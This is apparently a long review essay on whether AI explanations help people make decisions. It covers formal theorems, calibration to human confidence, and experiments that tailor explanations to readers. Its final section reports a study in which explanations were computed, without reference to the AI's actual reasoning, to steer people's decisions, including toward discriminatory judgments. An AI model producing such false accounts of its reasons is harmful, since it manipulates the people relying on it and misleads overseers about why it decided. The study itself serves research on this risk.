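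Verification depends more on the reader in some tasks than in others. Anyone can see that a path goes through a wall, so the maze program needed no information about its users, but judging whether a shadow on an X-ray is a lesion takes training. A program that represented what a doctor knows could choose evidence that the doctor can check, if such evidence exists. For predictions about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, there may be nothing that any reader could use to verify the answer.

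A user model could also help prevent false inferences. If a program could predict that a reader will take a highlighted "she" as proof that an answer is wrong, or a sensible-looking word as proof that it is right, it could warn against that conclusion. The reader would still need evidence about the answer itself. The machine-learning model's error rates for men and for women would help show whether it is biased, and every reader could be given the same figures.

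If readers generally trust the AI too much, telling everyone how accurate it is may be enough. A user model would be useful if some readers still trusted the AI too much and others too little, because the same warning could help the first group but lead the second to reject good advice.

A user model can't correct a wrong explanation. If the program has linked an architectural feature to the wrong style, correcting the error requires better evidence about architecture. Tailoring the false explanation to what a reader already believes could make the mistake harder to notice.

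## Formal arguments that an explanation's value depends on what the reader knows

An experiment can show that a particular explanation failed to help, but not whether any explanation of that kind could have helped. Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically by working out what a reader can learn from an explanation in principle. One group considered a reader who knows nothing about the task, and the other considered a reader who never overlooks anything. A standard explanation would not improve either reader's decisions.

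### The true rule, the model's rule and the model's errors

In a 2022 paper that they revised in 2023, Chen and colleagues define the three things a person might understand as functions. The true rule, f, gives the right answer for an input X. The model's rule, g, gives the model's prediction for X. The function z marks the model's errors:

z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise

For a lending model, f is whether an applicant repays, g is whether the model predicts that they will, and z is whether that prediction is wrong. A reader has their own version of each function in mind, and any of these versions may be wrong. The reader may also have task knowledge, such as the belief that people with steady jobs tend to repay. Chen and colleagues' definition of task knowledge includes mistaken beliefs but excludes general abilities, such as telling dark highlighting from light.

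Chen and colleagues then consider explanations that a program computes from g alone. These include LIME, SHAP, gradient methods and counterfactuals, which probe the model without using the right answer for the case. They prove two theorems about what such explanations can do for a reader with no knowledge of the task.

Theorem 1 applies when the reader doesn't see the prediction, as in forward simulation. An explanation can then help the reader guess the prediction, since the explanation and the prediction both come from g.

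Theorem 2 applies when the reader sees the prediction, as in most decisions with AI advice. In that case, the explanation can't tell the reader more about the right answer or the model's errors than the prediction already does. The proof uses a causal diagram in which the explanation is connected to the right answer only through the input and the model. Once those two are fixed, the explanation doesn't change the probability of any answer. Chen and colleagues also assume that g contains nothing that would improve its own prediction. A corollary is therefore that a reader without task knowledge, working with the model, can't outperform the model alone.

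Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic but understands no human language. If the program highlights "basketball" when the model answers "sports", the alien can learn to predict that answer. But the alien sees "basketball" only as a string of bits, so it can't tell whether the article is about sport. A human who saw the word highlighted in a report on a player's divorce could suspect a mistake.

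Theorem 2 also covers readers who already know the right answer to every case and so can spot a wrong prediction without an explanation. Explanations can therefore improve individual decisions only for readers who know something relevant but not the answer. Readers who know the answers can still use explanations to find out how a model will behave on other cases, which is why explanations can help developers debug. In the newsgroup demonstration, for example, the highlighted word "Posting" suggested that the classifier might fail on messages without the same headers.

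Readers who know the task can spot a mistake by seeing that the model used something irrelevant, or that it used something relevant in the wrong direction, for example by predicting that a defendant will reoffend because they are well educated. But this knowledge can also mislead. "Chicago" looks irrelevant to whether a hotel review is fake, but it was a useful clue in the data that Lai and Tan used. The hotels were all in Chicago, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. A reader who rejected predictions because "Chicago" was highlighted would often have been wrong. Task knowledge helps only if it is a good guide to the model's errors, and the theorems don't show how often it is.

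### Hiding the names of the features

Chen and colleagues hid the names of a model's features from some participants to imitate a lack of task knowledge. They asked 242 people to predict whether each of eight invented people earned more than $50,000. Each profile described someone in their twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties with only a middle-school education. An artificial model gave a prediction and highlighted either age or education as the reason. For 106 participants, the features appeared as "feature A" and "feature B", each with a number between 0 and 1.

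Participants agreed with 70.6% of the predictions when the names were hidden and 54.3% when they were visible. The researchers had made half of the predictions contradict the common belief that education matters more than age. Someone who relied only on that belief would have agreed half the time, which is close to the rate when the names were visible. Participants who couldn't see the names had little to rely on except the model.

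This comparison has two weaknesses. Participants in the hidden-name group read that a neural network had combined age, education and many other factors into the two features, which may have made the model sound more capable. The paper's appendix also lists agreement rates of 39% to 49% for this group on each of the eight profiles. Those figures can't average 70.6%, so at least one of the two reports must be wrong or measure something else.

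Another comparison better isolates the explanation's effect. Before the task, 70 of the participants who could see the names had said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. For four of their eight profiles, the model made the prediction they would expect. They agreed with the model 90.7% of the time when it highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. Only the highlighted feature differed, so the explanation probably caused the gap. The gap was 10 answers out of 140, eight of them about the young people with master's degrees.

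The prediction itself affected these participants' agreement far more than the highlighted feature did. When the prediction went against their expectations, they agreed with it only 22% to 25% of the time, whichever feature the model highlighted.

Chen and colleagues found that people judge a prediction partly by whether the explanation fits their expectations. Their experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show that judging this way makes people right more often. They acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test the theorems.

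### A reasoner who overlooks nothing

Guo and colleagues began with an ideal reasoner in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026). This reasoner sees the whole case and knows how often every combination of features, prediction and explanation occurs with each outcome. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so nobody with the same information can do better on average.

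Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation that a program computes from them. If R is the ideal reasoner's expected score with the information in brackets, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing because it is a fixed function of information the reasoner already has. A reasoner that has a loan application and the model's prediction loses nothing without the SHAP scores. If the reasoner has all the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant for the same reason.

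Explanations can still help people. A multiplication table follows entirely from the rules of arithmetic, but it helps anyone who can't multiply instantly. Guo and colleagues conclude that a developer who expects an explanation to help assumes that people miss something in the case. An explanation is valuable if it helps them use what they miss.

They define three values that separate what people could gain from what they actually gain. The table applies them to a hypothetical lender. Seventy percent of its applicants would repay, so approving everyone is right 70% of the time. Loan officers are right 80% of the time when they see the AI's prediction and 83% when they also see an explanation. An ideal reasoner would be right 90% of the time.

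| Value | What it compares | Hypothetical lender |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner who sees the case, and one who knows only the overall rates | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal reasoner who sees the case, and one who sees only what people decided without the explanation | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Behavioral | People who see the explanation, and people who don't | 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03 |

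The explanation gave the officers three of the ten points they were missing. Someone who knew only the behavioral value could not tell whether the explanation was weak or the officers had little left to gain.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the task. If the ideal reasoner scores barely better than someone who knows only the overall rates, no explanation of this kind is likely to help much, and a developer can find this out before recruiting participants. Guo and colleagues calculated the theoretic value from hospital records for a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, and it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from knowing only the overall rates. Without the rest of the patient's information, LIME and SHAP scores would have given the ideal reasoner only a small part of that gain, and less than similar cases would have.

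The human-complementary value does depend on the readers. If experienced officers were already right 89% of the time without the explanation, they could gain at most one percentage point from it, while novices at 75% could gain 15. The same SHAP scores could therefore help novices but be of almost no use to experienced officers.

These benchmarks fail if people know something that isn't in the data. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell, and so outperform an ideal reasoner who has only the records. Guo and colleagues handle this by also giving the reasoner the doctor's decisions, assuming that whatever the doctor noticed will have affected those decisions.

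### Two earlier experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the hotel-review experiment from 2018 and the beer- and book-review experiments from 2021. The table gives some of the behavioral values, which are the differences in accuracy between people who saw an explanation and people who did not.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
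| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random highlights | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the predicted answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for the predicted answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

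On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so people had a lot of room to improve. Guo and colleagues think this is why all three explanations helped. But the estimate of that room may be too high, because it implies that an ideal reasoner would get nearly every review right, while the classifier was right about only 87% of them.

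The random highlights are a more serious problem for the idea that explanations helped people use information they had missed. These highlights didn't show which words mattered, but they still raised accuracy by 0.07, probably by making people follow the more accurate model. Highlighting the right words added only about 0.03, and the two intervals overlap. Behavioral value counts any gain in accuracy, whether people understood more or just deferred more to the model.

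The explanations by themselves added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions about the beer and book reviews. Highlighting the evidence for the predicted answer on book reviews was a partial exception. Guo and colleagues argue that a researcher who had calculated in advance how much information the explanations would add would have expected them to fail.

That conclusion is too strong. By Guo and colleagues' own account, an explanation that contains little information can still be valuable if it helps people use the information in the case. A highlight might have directed someone to a sarcastic sentence they had skimmed over, and the calculation leaves out this kind of benefit. In the hospital example, the explanations also added little by themselves, but they still saw a lot of potential for better use of the patients' data. A low figure is a reason to doubt an explanation,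 but the framework can't yet predict which explanations will fail.

They still offer useful practical advice, which is to test people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choose the explanation that supplies the most of it.

An explanation may supply the relevant information without helping the reader much. In another demonstration, a language model simulated a person judging whether a second model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations described patterns in the second model's internal activity. Three of these patterns gave an ideal reasoner almost all the available information, but raised the simulated judge's accuracy by only 0.02. Five patterns raised it by 0.04.

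### The reply to the verifiability view

Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld's view that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. They argue that this view holds only if the explanation itself reveals the right answer, and that it leaves out what people can learn by combining an explanation with the prediction and the case. For example, telling a doctor that a model is often wrong doesn't verify any single diagnosis, but it may lead the doctor to give more weight to signs the model never saw and so make a better decision.

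This reply is only partly fair. A reader learns nothing from a highlighted path through a maze until they compare it with the walls, so Fok and Weld's main example already depends on combining the explanation with the case. The two sides actually disagree about information that makes an answer more or less likely without settling it. Guo and colleagues are right that this kind of information, such as the model's error rate, can improve decisions.

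### Telling readers how often the model is right

The ideal reasoner already knows how often the model is right in every kind of case, but real readers rarely do. Guo and colleagues also consider an "uninformed" reader, who does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the outcomes. This reader has no basis for judging a prediction or an explanation, and would need direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

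Theorem 2 doesn't rule out giving readers that probability. It covers explanations that a program computes from the model alone, whereas calculating an error rate also requires the correct answers for past cases. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

The same sentence can help readers who know different things. Suppose half of all reviews are fake and the model calls a particular review fake, with "Chicago" highlighted. If the model is 90% accurate, the odds are 9 to 1 that the review is fake. One reader judges from the text alone that the review is four times as likely to be genuine as fake. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4 that it is fake, so this reader should accept the prediction. Another reader used to work at the hotel and recognises details that make the review 19 times as likely to be genuine as fake. The odds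 are then 19 to 9 that it is genuine, so this reader should reject the prediction.

The calculation assumes that the reader's evidence and the model's are independent once we know whether the review is fake. The program had no user model and showed both readers the same words. Each reader supplied their own knowledge of the task.

Error rates could even help the alien. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 articles into sport and law, and is right on 95% of the 700 where "basketball" matters most but on only 40% of the 300 where "court" does. Always following the model gives 785 right answers. An alien who knows these rates can reverse the model's answer whenever "court" matters most and get 845.

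This doesn't contradict the corollary, because calculating the error rates requires the right answers as well as the model's. The developer could also reverse the model's answers in the group where it is usually wrong. The model would then be right more than half the time in both groups, so the alien should always follow it and would lose its advantage. The alien could still use the error rates to decide which articles to pass to someone who can read. A reader still needs task knowledge to outperform a model without such easily corrected faults.

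In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether people use error rates well. Their 225 crowdworkers identified fake reviews, classified satellite images or named birds. Participants with AI advice learned that the AI was 90% accurate overall. Ten of their 30 cases came from two groups of cases on which the AI did much worse, and some participants also saw its accuracy on those groups.

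Warning people about the AI's weaknesses could raise accuracy in two ways. People corrected some of the AI's mistakes on the types of cases the warnings covered, and they tended to rely on it more for the other cases. The benefit depended on the task, because a warning adds little if people would have noticed the mistake anyway or can't find the right answer themselves. For example, someone who learns that the AI is poor at telling two birds apart may be no better at it. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. Each condition had only 25 people per task, so the study may have missed smaller effects.

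Wording matters too, as Lai and Tan found when they explained "50%" as "correct 5 out of 10 times". Error rates for narrow groups of cases can be unreliable. If a model was right on 18 of 20 past reviews that mentioned Chicago, its true accuracy on such reviews could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%.

The proofs also take the model as given. An auditor may want to know which of several possible models an organisation is using, or whether a model has learned to discriminate. Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, so even an ideal reasoner with these questions can learn something new from an explanation. The result about the ideal reasoner therefore applies to people deciding individual cases, but not necessarily to people investigating the model.

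### Task knowledge in the reader or in the program

Chen and colleagues conclude that "human intuitions are necessary for generating and evaluating machine explanations". This combines the claim that readers need task knowledge to benefit from an explanation with the claim that the program producing the explanation needs a representation of that knowledge, which would be a user model.

The proofs support only the claim about readers. In Chen and colleagues' diagram of an explanation that works, the reader has the task knowledge, and the program still computes the explanation from g alone. The explanation prompts the reader to recall something relevant to whether the model is wrong. For example, a program can highlight "basketball" in an article about a divorce without representing what anyone knows about either subject.

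Experiments also count against the claim that a user model is necessary. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance when people solved large mazes, and heat maps made factory workers more accurate, although neither program had a user model. The developers had chosen displays that nearly all their readers could interpret.

Guo and colleagues' framework also requires someone to find out what readers miss, but a researcher could test a sample of people and then pick one explanation for everyone. A user model is more likely to be worthwhile if readers miss different things, or if what they miss varies from case to case.

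*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) comes closest to proving that a program should take account of its reader. It shows that a confidence score can be perfectly accurate on average and still prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. In the following invented example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient based on a first impression and an AI's estimate of the chance that treatment will help. The table shows the percentage of patients whom treatment actually helps in each of four equally sized groups.

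| | AI's estimate is 40% | AI's estimate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans against treatment | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor leans towards treatment | 70% | 40% |

The AI's estimates are right on average, since 40% and 60% are the averages of the two columns. The doctor's impressions are informative too. But treatment helps only 40% of patients when the doctor and the AI both favour it, perhaps because they reacted to the same misleading symptom. The best policy is to treat only the groups at 70% and 80%, which is the right decision for 75% of patients.

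Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational doctor who treats a patient would also treat one for whom the AI or the doctor is more confident. A doctor who treats the 80% group must then treat the 40% group as well, and can be right for at most 70% of patients. They prove that if the chance of benefit never falls as the AI's or the doctor's confidence rises, a doctor can follow this rule and still make the best decisions. A program can meet this condition by adjusting its score to the doctor's confidence. In the example, it would show 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on the doctor's impression.

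That adjustment uses a simple user model, because the program must represent how confident this doctor is about this patient. The user model is not strictly necessary, since the developer could give every doctor the table and let each one look up the right group. But the doctor would then have to accept a rule that recommends against treatment exactly when both parties favour it.

Adjusted scores can also make the best rule easier to learn, according to Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. With five levels of human confidence and 100 possible AI scores, a person may have to learn what to do in 500 situations. But if the scores fit the person's confidence perfectly, the best rule is one cut-off score for each confidence level, so the person has only five cut-offs to learn.

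They express this as regret, the total utility a person loses while learning. With H levels of human confidence, B possible scores and T decisions, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). They also give a learning method for when the scores fit perfectly. Its regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), a bound that doesn't depend on the number of possible scores. Both results assume that people learn the right answer after every decision, which isn't possible for loan officers.

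The measured benefit of adjusting scores is small so far. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the adjustment in a card game with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. When the original scores fitted people's confidence badly, adjusting them raised the share of best possible guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence was strong for people whose first guess was the best one and weak for the others.

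A program can also use a record of what people miss to produce the explanation itself. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to do this. The adapted version shows how the features affect the amount of useful information that the prediction adds to people's recorded decisions, rather than how they contribute to the prediction itself. In an online experiment, people who saw this alongside ordinary SHAP scores improved more on their unaided performance than people who saw only ordinary SHAP scores or no explanation.

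This, unlike the proofs, is evidence that representing readers' knowledge can make an explanation more useful. But the program used the decisions of people in general, so it would produce the same explanation for an expert and a novice judging the same case.

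## Experiments that fit the explanation to the reader

A program's model of its reader can be more or less detailed. The crudest model is a developer's assumption about how a typical reader will respond. A model based on more information might use answers from a sample of people, a measured trait such as how much someone enjoys hard thinking, or an estimate of what a particular person believes.

To show that fitting the explanation to the reader is what helps, an experiment needs a control group that sees a generic explanation with the same content. Otherwise, readers might do better only because the fitted explanation contained an extra fact or had a clearer layout.

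### Assuming how people learn from examples

Bayesian teaching chooses an explanation by calculating what a learner would conclude from each candidate. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the rule as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) × P(x) / Σ [ P_L(Θ | x′) × P(x′) ]

Here Θ is the conclusion the reader should reach, and x is a candidate explanation. P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model, which predicts how likely the reader is to reach that conclusion after seeing x. P(x) is the weight x has before the program applies the learner model, and the sum runs over all the candidates. P_T(x | Θ) is the probability that the program chooses x.

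Suppose a program has three equally weighted explanations, and the learner model predicts that they would lead a reader to the right conclusion 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. The program would choose them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. If the real reader's success rates were in the reverse order, the program would choose the worst explanation most often.

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used the method to explain an image classifier. Participants guessed which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", the classifier had given a photograph. The program chose two example photographs for each label and added saliency maps. The program's model of the learner was nearly a copy of the classifier, with a different final layer, so it modeled everyone as learning from examples much as this network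 does.

The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly.

| | No explanation | Chosen examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label a photograph as they would, so they predicted its right answers well and its mistakes badly. Explanations made them more willing to expect a mistake, which raised their overall score because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If it had been right on 84% of them, and people had predicted its right answers and its mistakes as accurately as they did here, explanations would have lowered the score from about 77% to 73%.

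This comparison also mixes the effect of the learner model with the effect of having any explanation. Other groups are a better control because they saw example photographs that the program picked without favouring helpful ones. Compared with those photographs, the helpful examples improved people's predictions when the classifier was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

The saliency maps helped people anticipate the classifier's mistakes. But Yang and colleagues found that choosing pixels by Bayesian teaching is mathematically equivalent to an existing saliency method, so a developer could have produced the same maps without considering the reader.

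### Measuring what people expect a map to show

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, built a learner model from measurements of people. They propose that readers start by expecting an AI to give the answer they would give themselves. Readers then compare the AI's saliency map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. In symbols,

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ [ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x) ]

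p(e | c, x) = λ × exp[ −λ × (1 − similarity) ]

The formula gives the predicted probability that a reader who has seen map e will think the AI gave photograph x the label c. The researchers measured P(c | x), the same probability without a map, in a separate group of 41 people. To find the similarity, they asked other participants to mark the areas that mattered for each label, averaged the drawings, and compared the average with the AI's map. The number λ controls how sharply a mismatch lowers a label's probability.

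Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that the AI labeled a photograph "toaster" and a 30% chance that it labeled it "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the areas people marked for the toaster and 0.8 to those they marked for the quill. With λ = 3, the formula predicts that seeing the map will raise readers' estimate for "quill" from 30% to 72%.

The researchers tested the formula on 46 people who saw maps for 89 photographs. The formula's predictions of how often people would guess the AI's answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual rates. Some of that agreement comes from the measurements without maps, since people probably find the same photographs hard either way. But the full formula predicted people's answers significantly better than those measurements alone.

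For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the AI's answers less accurately with the map than without it. The formula tracked these losses as well as the gains, so a developer might use it to spot misleading maps before anyone sees them. Yang and colleagues did not test whether removing or replacing such maps would help. Their method also needs people to draw on every photograph first, which would be impractical for a program that constantly receives new images.

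### Contrasting the AI's answer with a likely mistake

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, but a contrastive explanation gives reasons for preferring that answer to a specific alternative, such as reasons for giving a patient one drug instead of another. It should be most useful when the alternative is the answer the reader had in mind.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, was 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and liked indoor group activities. A simulated AI suggested pilates for her.

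To explain this, the program first predicted the wrong answer that people were most likely to give, using a model trained on other crowdworkers' unaided choices. For Natalie, this was resistance training. The program then compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the differences. GPT-4 turned these into a short explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. Participants also read on the screen that many people would choose resistance training.

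A second group saw an ordinary explanation, which listed every reason for choosing pilates. A third saw a contrast with a random exercise, and a fourth chose an exercise first and then saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with their own answer. A fifth group had no AI. The 628 participants included in the analysis each answered five questions alone, then 14 in their assigned condition, then five more alone. The AI's suggestions were right 71.4% of the time.

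| | AI's wrong suggestions followed | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 58% | 47% |

Contrasts with the predicted mistake taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did, but they did not improve decisions while the AI was available. With the AI, people who saw these contrasts were 56% accurate and those who saw ordinary explanations were 58% accurate, which was not a significant difference.

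The ordinary explanation is a poor control for fit because it was longer and mentioned no alternative. The random contrast is a much better control because it had the same layout and also presented its alternative as many people's choice. People who saw the predicted mistake scored six points higher in the final test than people who saw the random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the character's needs, which may have narrowed the gap.

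People who saw contrasts with their own answers did not learn significantly more or less than people who saw contrasts with a predicted common mistake, but they felt less competent than that group. The timing also differed between the groups, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of knowing the reader more accurately.

None of the contrasts significantly reduced overreliance. In the predicted condition, when the AI was wrong, the program also chose a wrong alternative, so participants read a comparison of two wrong choices. People who had answered first could have chosen the right exercise and then read an argument against it. In the 2021 experiment with photographs of meals, making people think before they saw an explanation had reduced overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that it didn't here because explanations aimed at a person's own choice were more persuasive.

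### Greying out irrelevant words

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used people's judgements to filter LIME's highlights. A classifier rated film reviews as positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words with the highest scores. A panel of about 40 crowdworkers marked whether each highlighted word in ten reviews was relevant. The researchers trained a simple model on the panel's majority votes, then used it on new reviews to grey out the highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant.

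Other crowdworkers then judged 20 reviews each, with about 40 people per condition. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. The control group saw LIME's original highlights, and the other group saw the same words, with the only difference being that some were grey.

When each participant saw a different random selection of reviews, greying out words significantly raised accuracy, from 74.6% to 81.8%, and significantly lowered overreliance, from 44.4% to 31.5%. The reported averages imply that people accepted about 94% of the AI's right answers with the original highlights and 95% with the filtered ones, so they became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical.

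The filter probably worked by removing words that had misled the classifier. On reviews that the AI got wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. According to Chen and colleagues' theory, readers need this kind of contrast between the model's reasons and their own knowledge of the task.

But the result may have little to do with knowing the reader. Everyone who read a given review saw the same words greyed out. The words that the filter greyed out most often included "this", "is" and "and", which a developer could remove with a standard list of common words. Lai and colleagues didn't test a group with such a list, so they can't show that the panel's judgements were necessary.

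The benefit also depended on which reviews were used. When Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with one fixed set of 20 reviews, they found no significant difference in accuracy or overreliance, and accuracy was slightly lower with the filter. The result from randomly selected reviews is more likely to generalise because it covers more reviews, but the groups were so small that it needs replication.

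### Traits that might guide the choice

A program could give readers a questionnaire and choose an explanation based on the result. The questionnaire could measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but the experiments with meals and mazes gave inconsistent evidence about this trait.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications. Depending on the condition, participants had no AI, the AI's advice alone, or the advice with an explanation based on similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups gave most weight to the details of the loan, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction, confidence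 and accuracy.

The type of explanation mattered more. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of AI support. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but these explanations improved overall accuracy and made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right. Cau and Spano still recommend tailoring explanations to personality and other characteristics, though their results do not support tailoring them to need for cognition, at least on this task.

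In the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference by need for cognition. They did find a significant difference by actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh new evidence against one's own beliefs. Among people who saw contrasts with the predicted mistake, those high in this trait scored 52% on the final test, compared with 42% for those low in it.

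A program can't use that gap alone to decide what to show each group, because less open-minded people might still learn more from contrasts than from any other explanation. Choosing by trait makes sense only if the best explanation differs between the groups, and neither study assigned explanations by trait to test whether it does.

### Modelling one reader

Before using a panel, Lai and colleagues trained a separate filter for each person. In this study of 118 people, two groups first worked through ten reviews. One group wrote down the words that mattered to them, and the other marked whether they agreed with LIME's highlights. The filter then greyed out words in 20 new reviews based on each person's answers. A control group saw the original highlights.

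The personal filters did not significantly change accuracy or overreliance. People with personal filters thought the AI was more useful but found the study more mentally demanding. The increase in usefulness ratings disappeared when other people used a filter trained on the panel, so Lai and colleagues attribute the increase to people having had a say in the explanation.

Some of the personal models were poor. People who thought of words themselves gave only about 11 on average, mostly positive ones such as "masterpiece" and "good". The program learned too little from them about negative words and often greyed out informative words such as "best" and "like". On one positive review that the AI had classified as negative, it left "this" and "to" highlighted as negative evidence, and people in this group were more likely to accept the mistake. Those who marked LIME's highlights approved about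 52 words on average, and their filters were better.

These results don't show that a panel works better than a personal model. Lai and colleagues tested the personal filters only on the fixed set of reviews, where the panel's filter also failed, and never compared the two on the same random selection.

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled how individuals reason about feature scores. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Some participants saw unsigned scores, which showed how important each feature was but not which answer it favoured. Others saw signed scores, which showed both.

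People read the unsigned scores in several ways:

- They looked only at the features with the highest scores and recalled wines with similar values.
- They worked out which answer each feature favoured and added up the scores.
- They looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values, for example by expecting one answer whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol.
- They gave up on the explanation and relied on a few features that had seemed important throughout.

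CoAX turns each strategy into a calculation. For people who add up scores, the probability that they will choose the first of two labels is

P(first label) = σ( ζ × Σ aᵣ × yᵣ )

The score of feature r is aᵣ, and yᵣ is +1 if the reader thinks the feature favours the first label and −1 otherwise. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and ζ controls how strongly the total affects the choice. When the display doesn't show which label a feature favours, the program estimates yᵣ from past cases that the reader is likely to remember, giving more weight to recent and similar ones.

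The researchers then collected predictions from 335 crowdworkers and found the strategy and settings that best matched each person's answers. With unsigned scores, 37% to 39% of sessions fitted the adding strategy, depending on the dataset. In another 22% to 35%, people seemed to ignore the explanation. With signed scores, everyone fitted the adding strategy except those the program classified as guessing.

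The differences between readers largely disappeared when the display showed which answer each feature favoured. A developer who saw only the unsigned scores might have built a user model to detect who was misreading them. Showing everyone the direction would be simpler and would probably work better.

CoAX matched people's answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did. With signed scores, it assigned a typical probability of about 73% to the answers people chose, compared with 65% for the best of the other models. But CoAX has more adjustable settings, and on a measure that penalises these, a small neural network did better with signed scores (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The researchers made the comparison on the same answers they had used to fit CoAX, so it doesn't show how well CoAX would predict a person's next answer.

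Rawshan and colleagues propose CoAX as a cheap way to try out explanation designs before testing them on people, but they did not use it to choose explanations for anyone. They also warn that it covers only predictions of an AI's output. A developer who optimised explanations for CoAX alone could end up with ones that help its simulated readers but not real people.

### Explanations computed to change decisions

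A program that can predict how people respond to an explanation can also search for the explanation that produces a chosen response. Li and Yin (2024) did this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* for four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxicity in text.

The researchers first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to an AI's predictions and feature scores. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the scores. The network was correct 65% to 79% of the time.

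To make an explanation, the program started with random scores and adjusted them in small steps until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. The only other requirement was that the scores add up in favour of the AI's prediction. The program never used the AI model itself, so the scores showed almost nothing about why the AI made its prediction.

In one experiment, the researchers altered the scores people saw to try to steer them towards the output of a method that combines people's unaided judgements with the AI's. This method was generally more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered scores were significantly more accurate than people who saw SHAP or LIME. The exception was toxicity, where people who saw SHAP or LIME were already right more than 80% of the time.

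The altered scores carried hints about a more accurate answer, which the other groups never received, so the SHAP and LIME explanations did not control for this extra information. Showing people that answer openly might have helped as much, without giving a false account of the AI's reasons. Li and Yin also recruited the altered-score participants in a separate round, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

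In another experiment, the researchers tried to steer people towards discriminatory judgments, such as that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. The altered scores made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the tasks, and had a marginal effect in the toxicity task. Everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same cases, so the explanations probably caused the difference.

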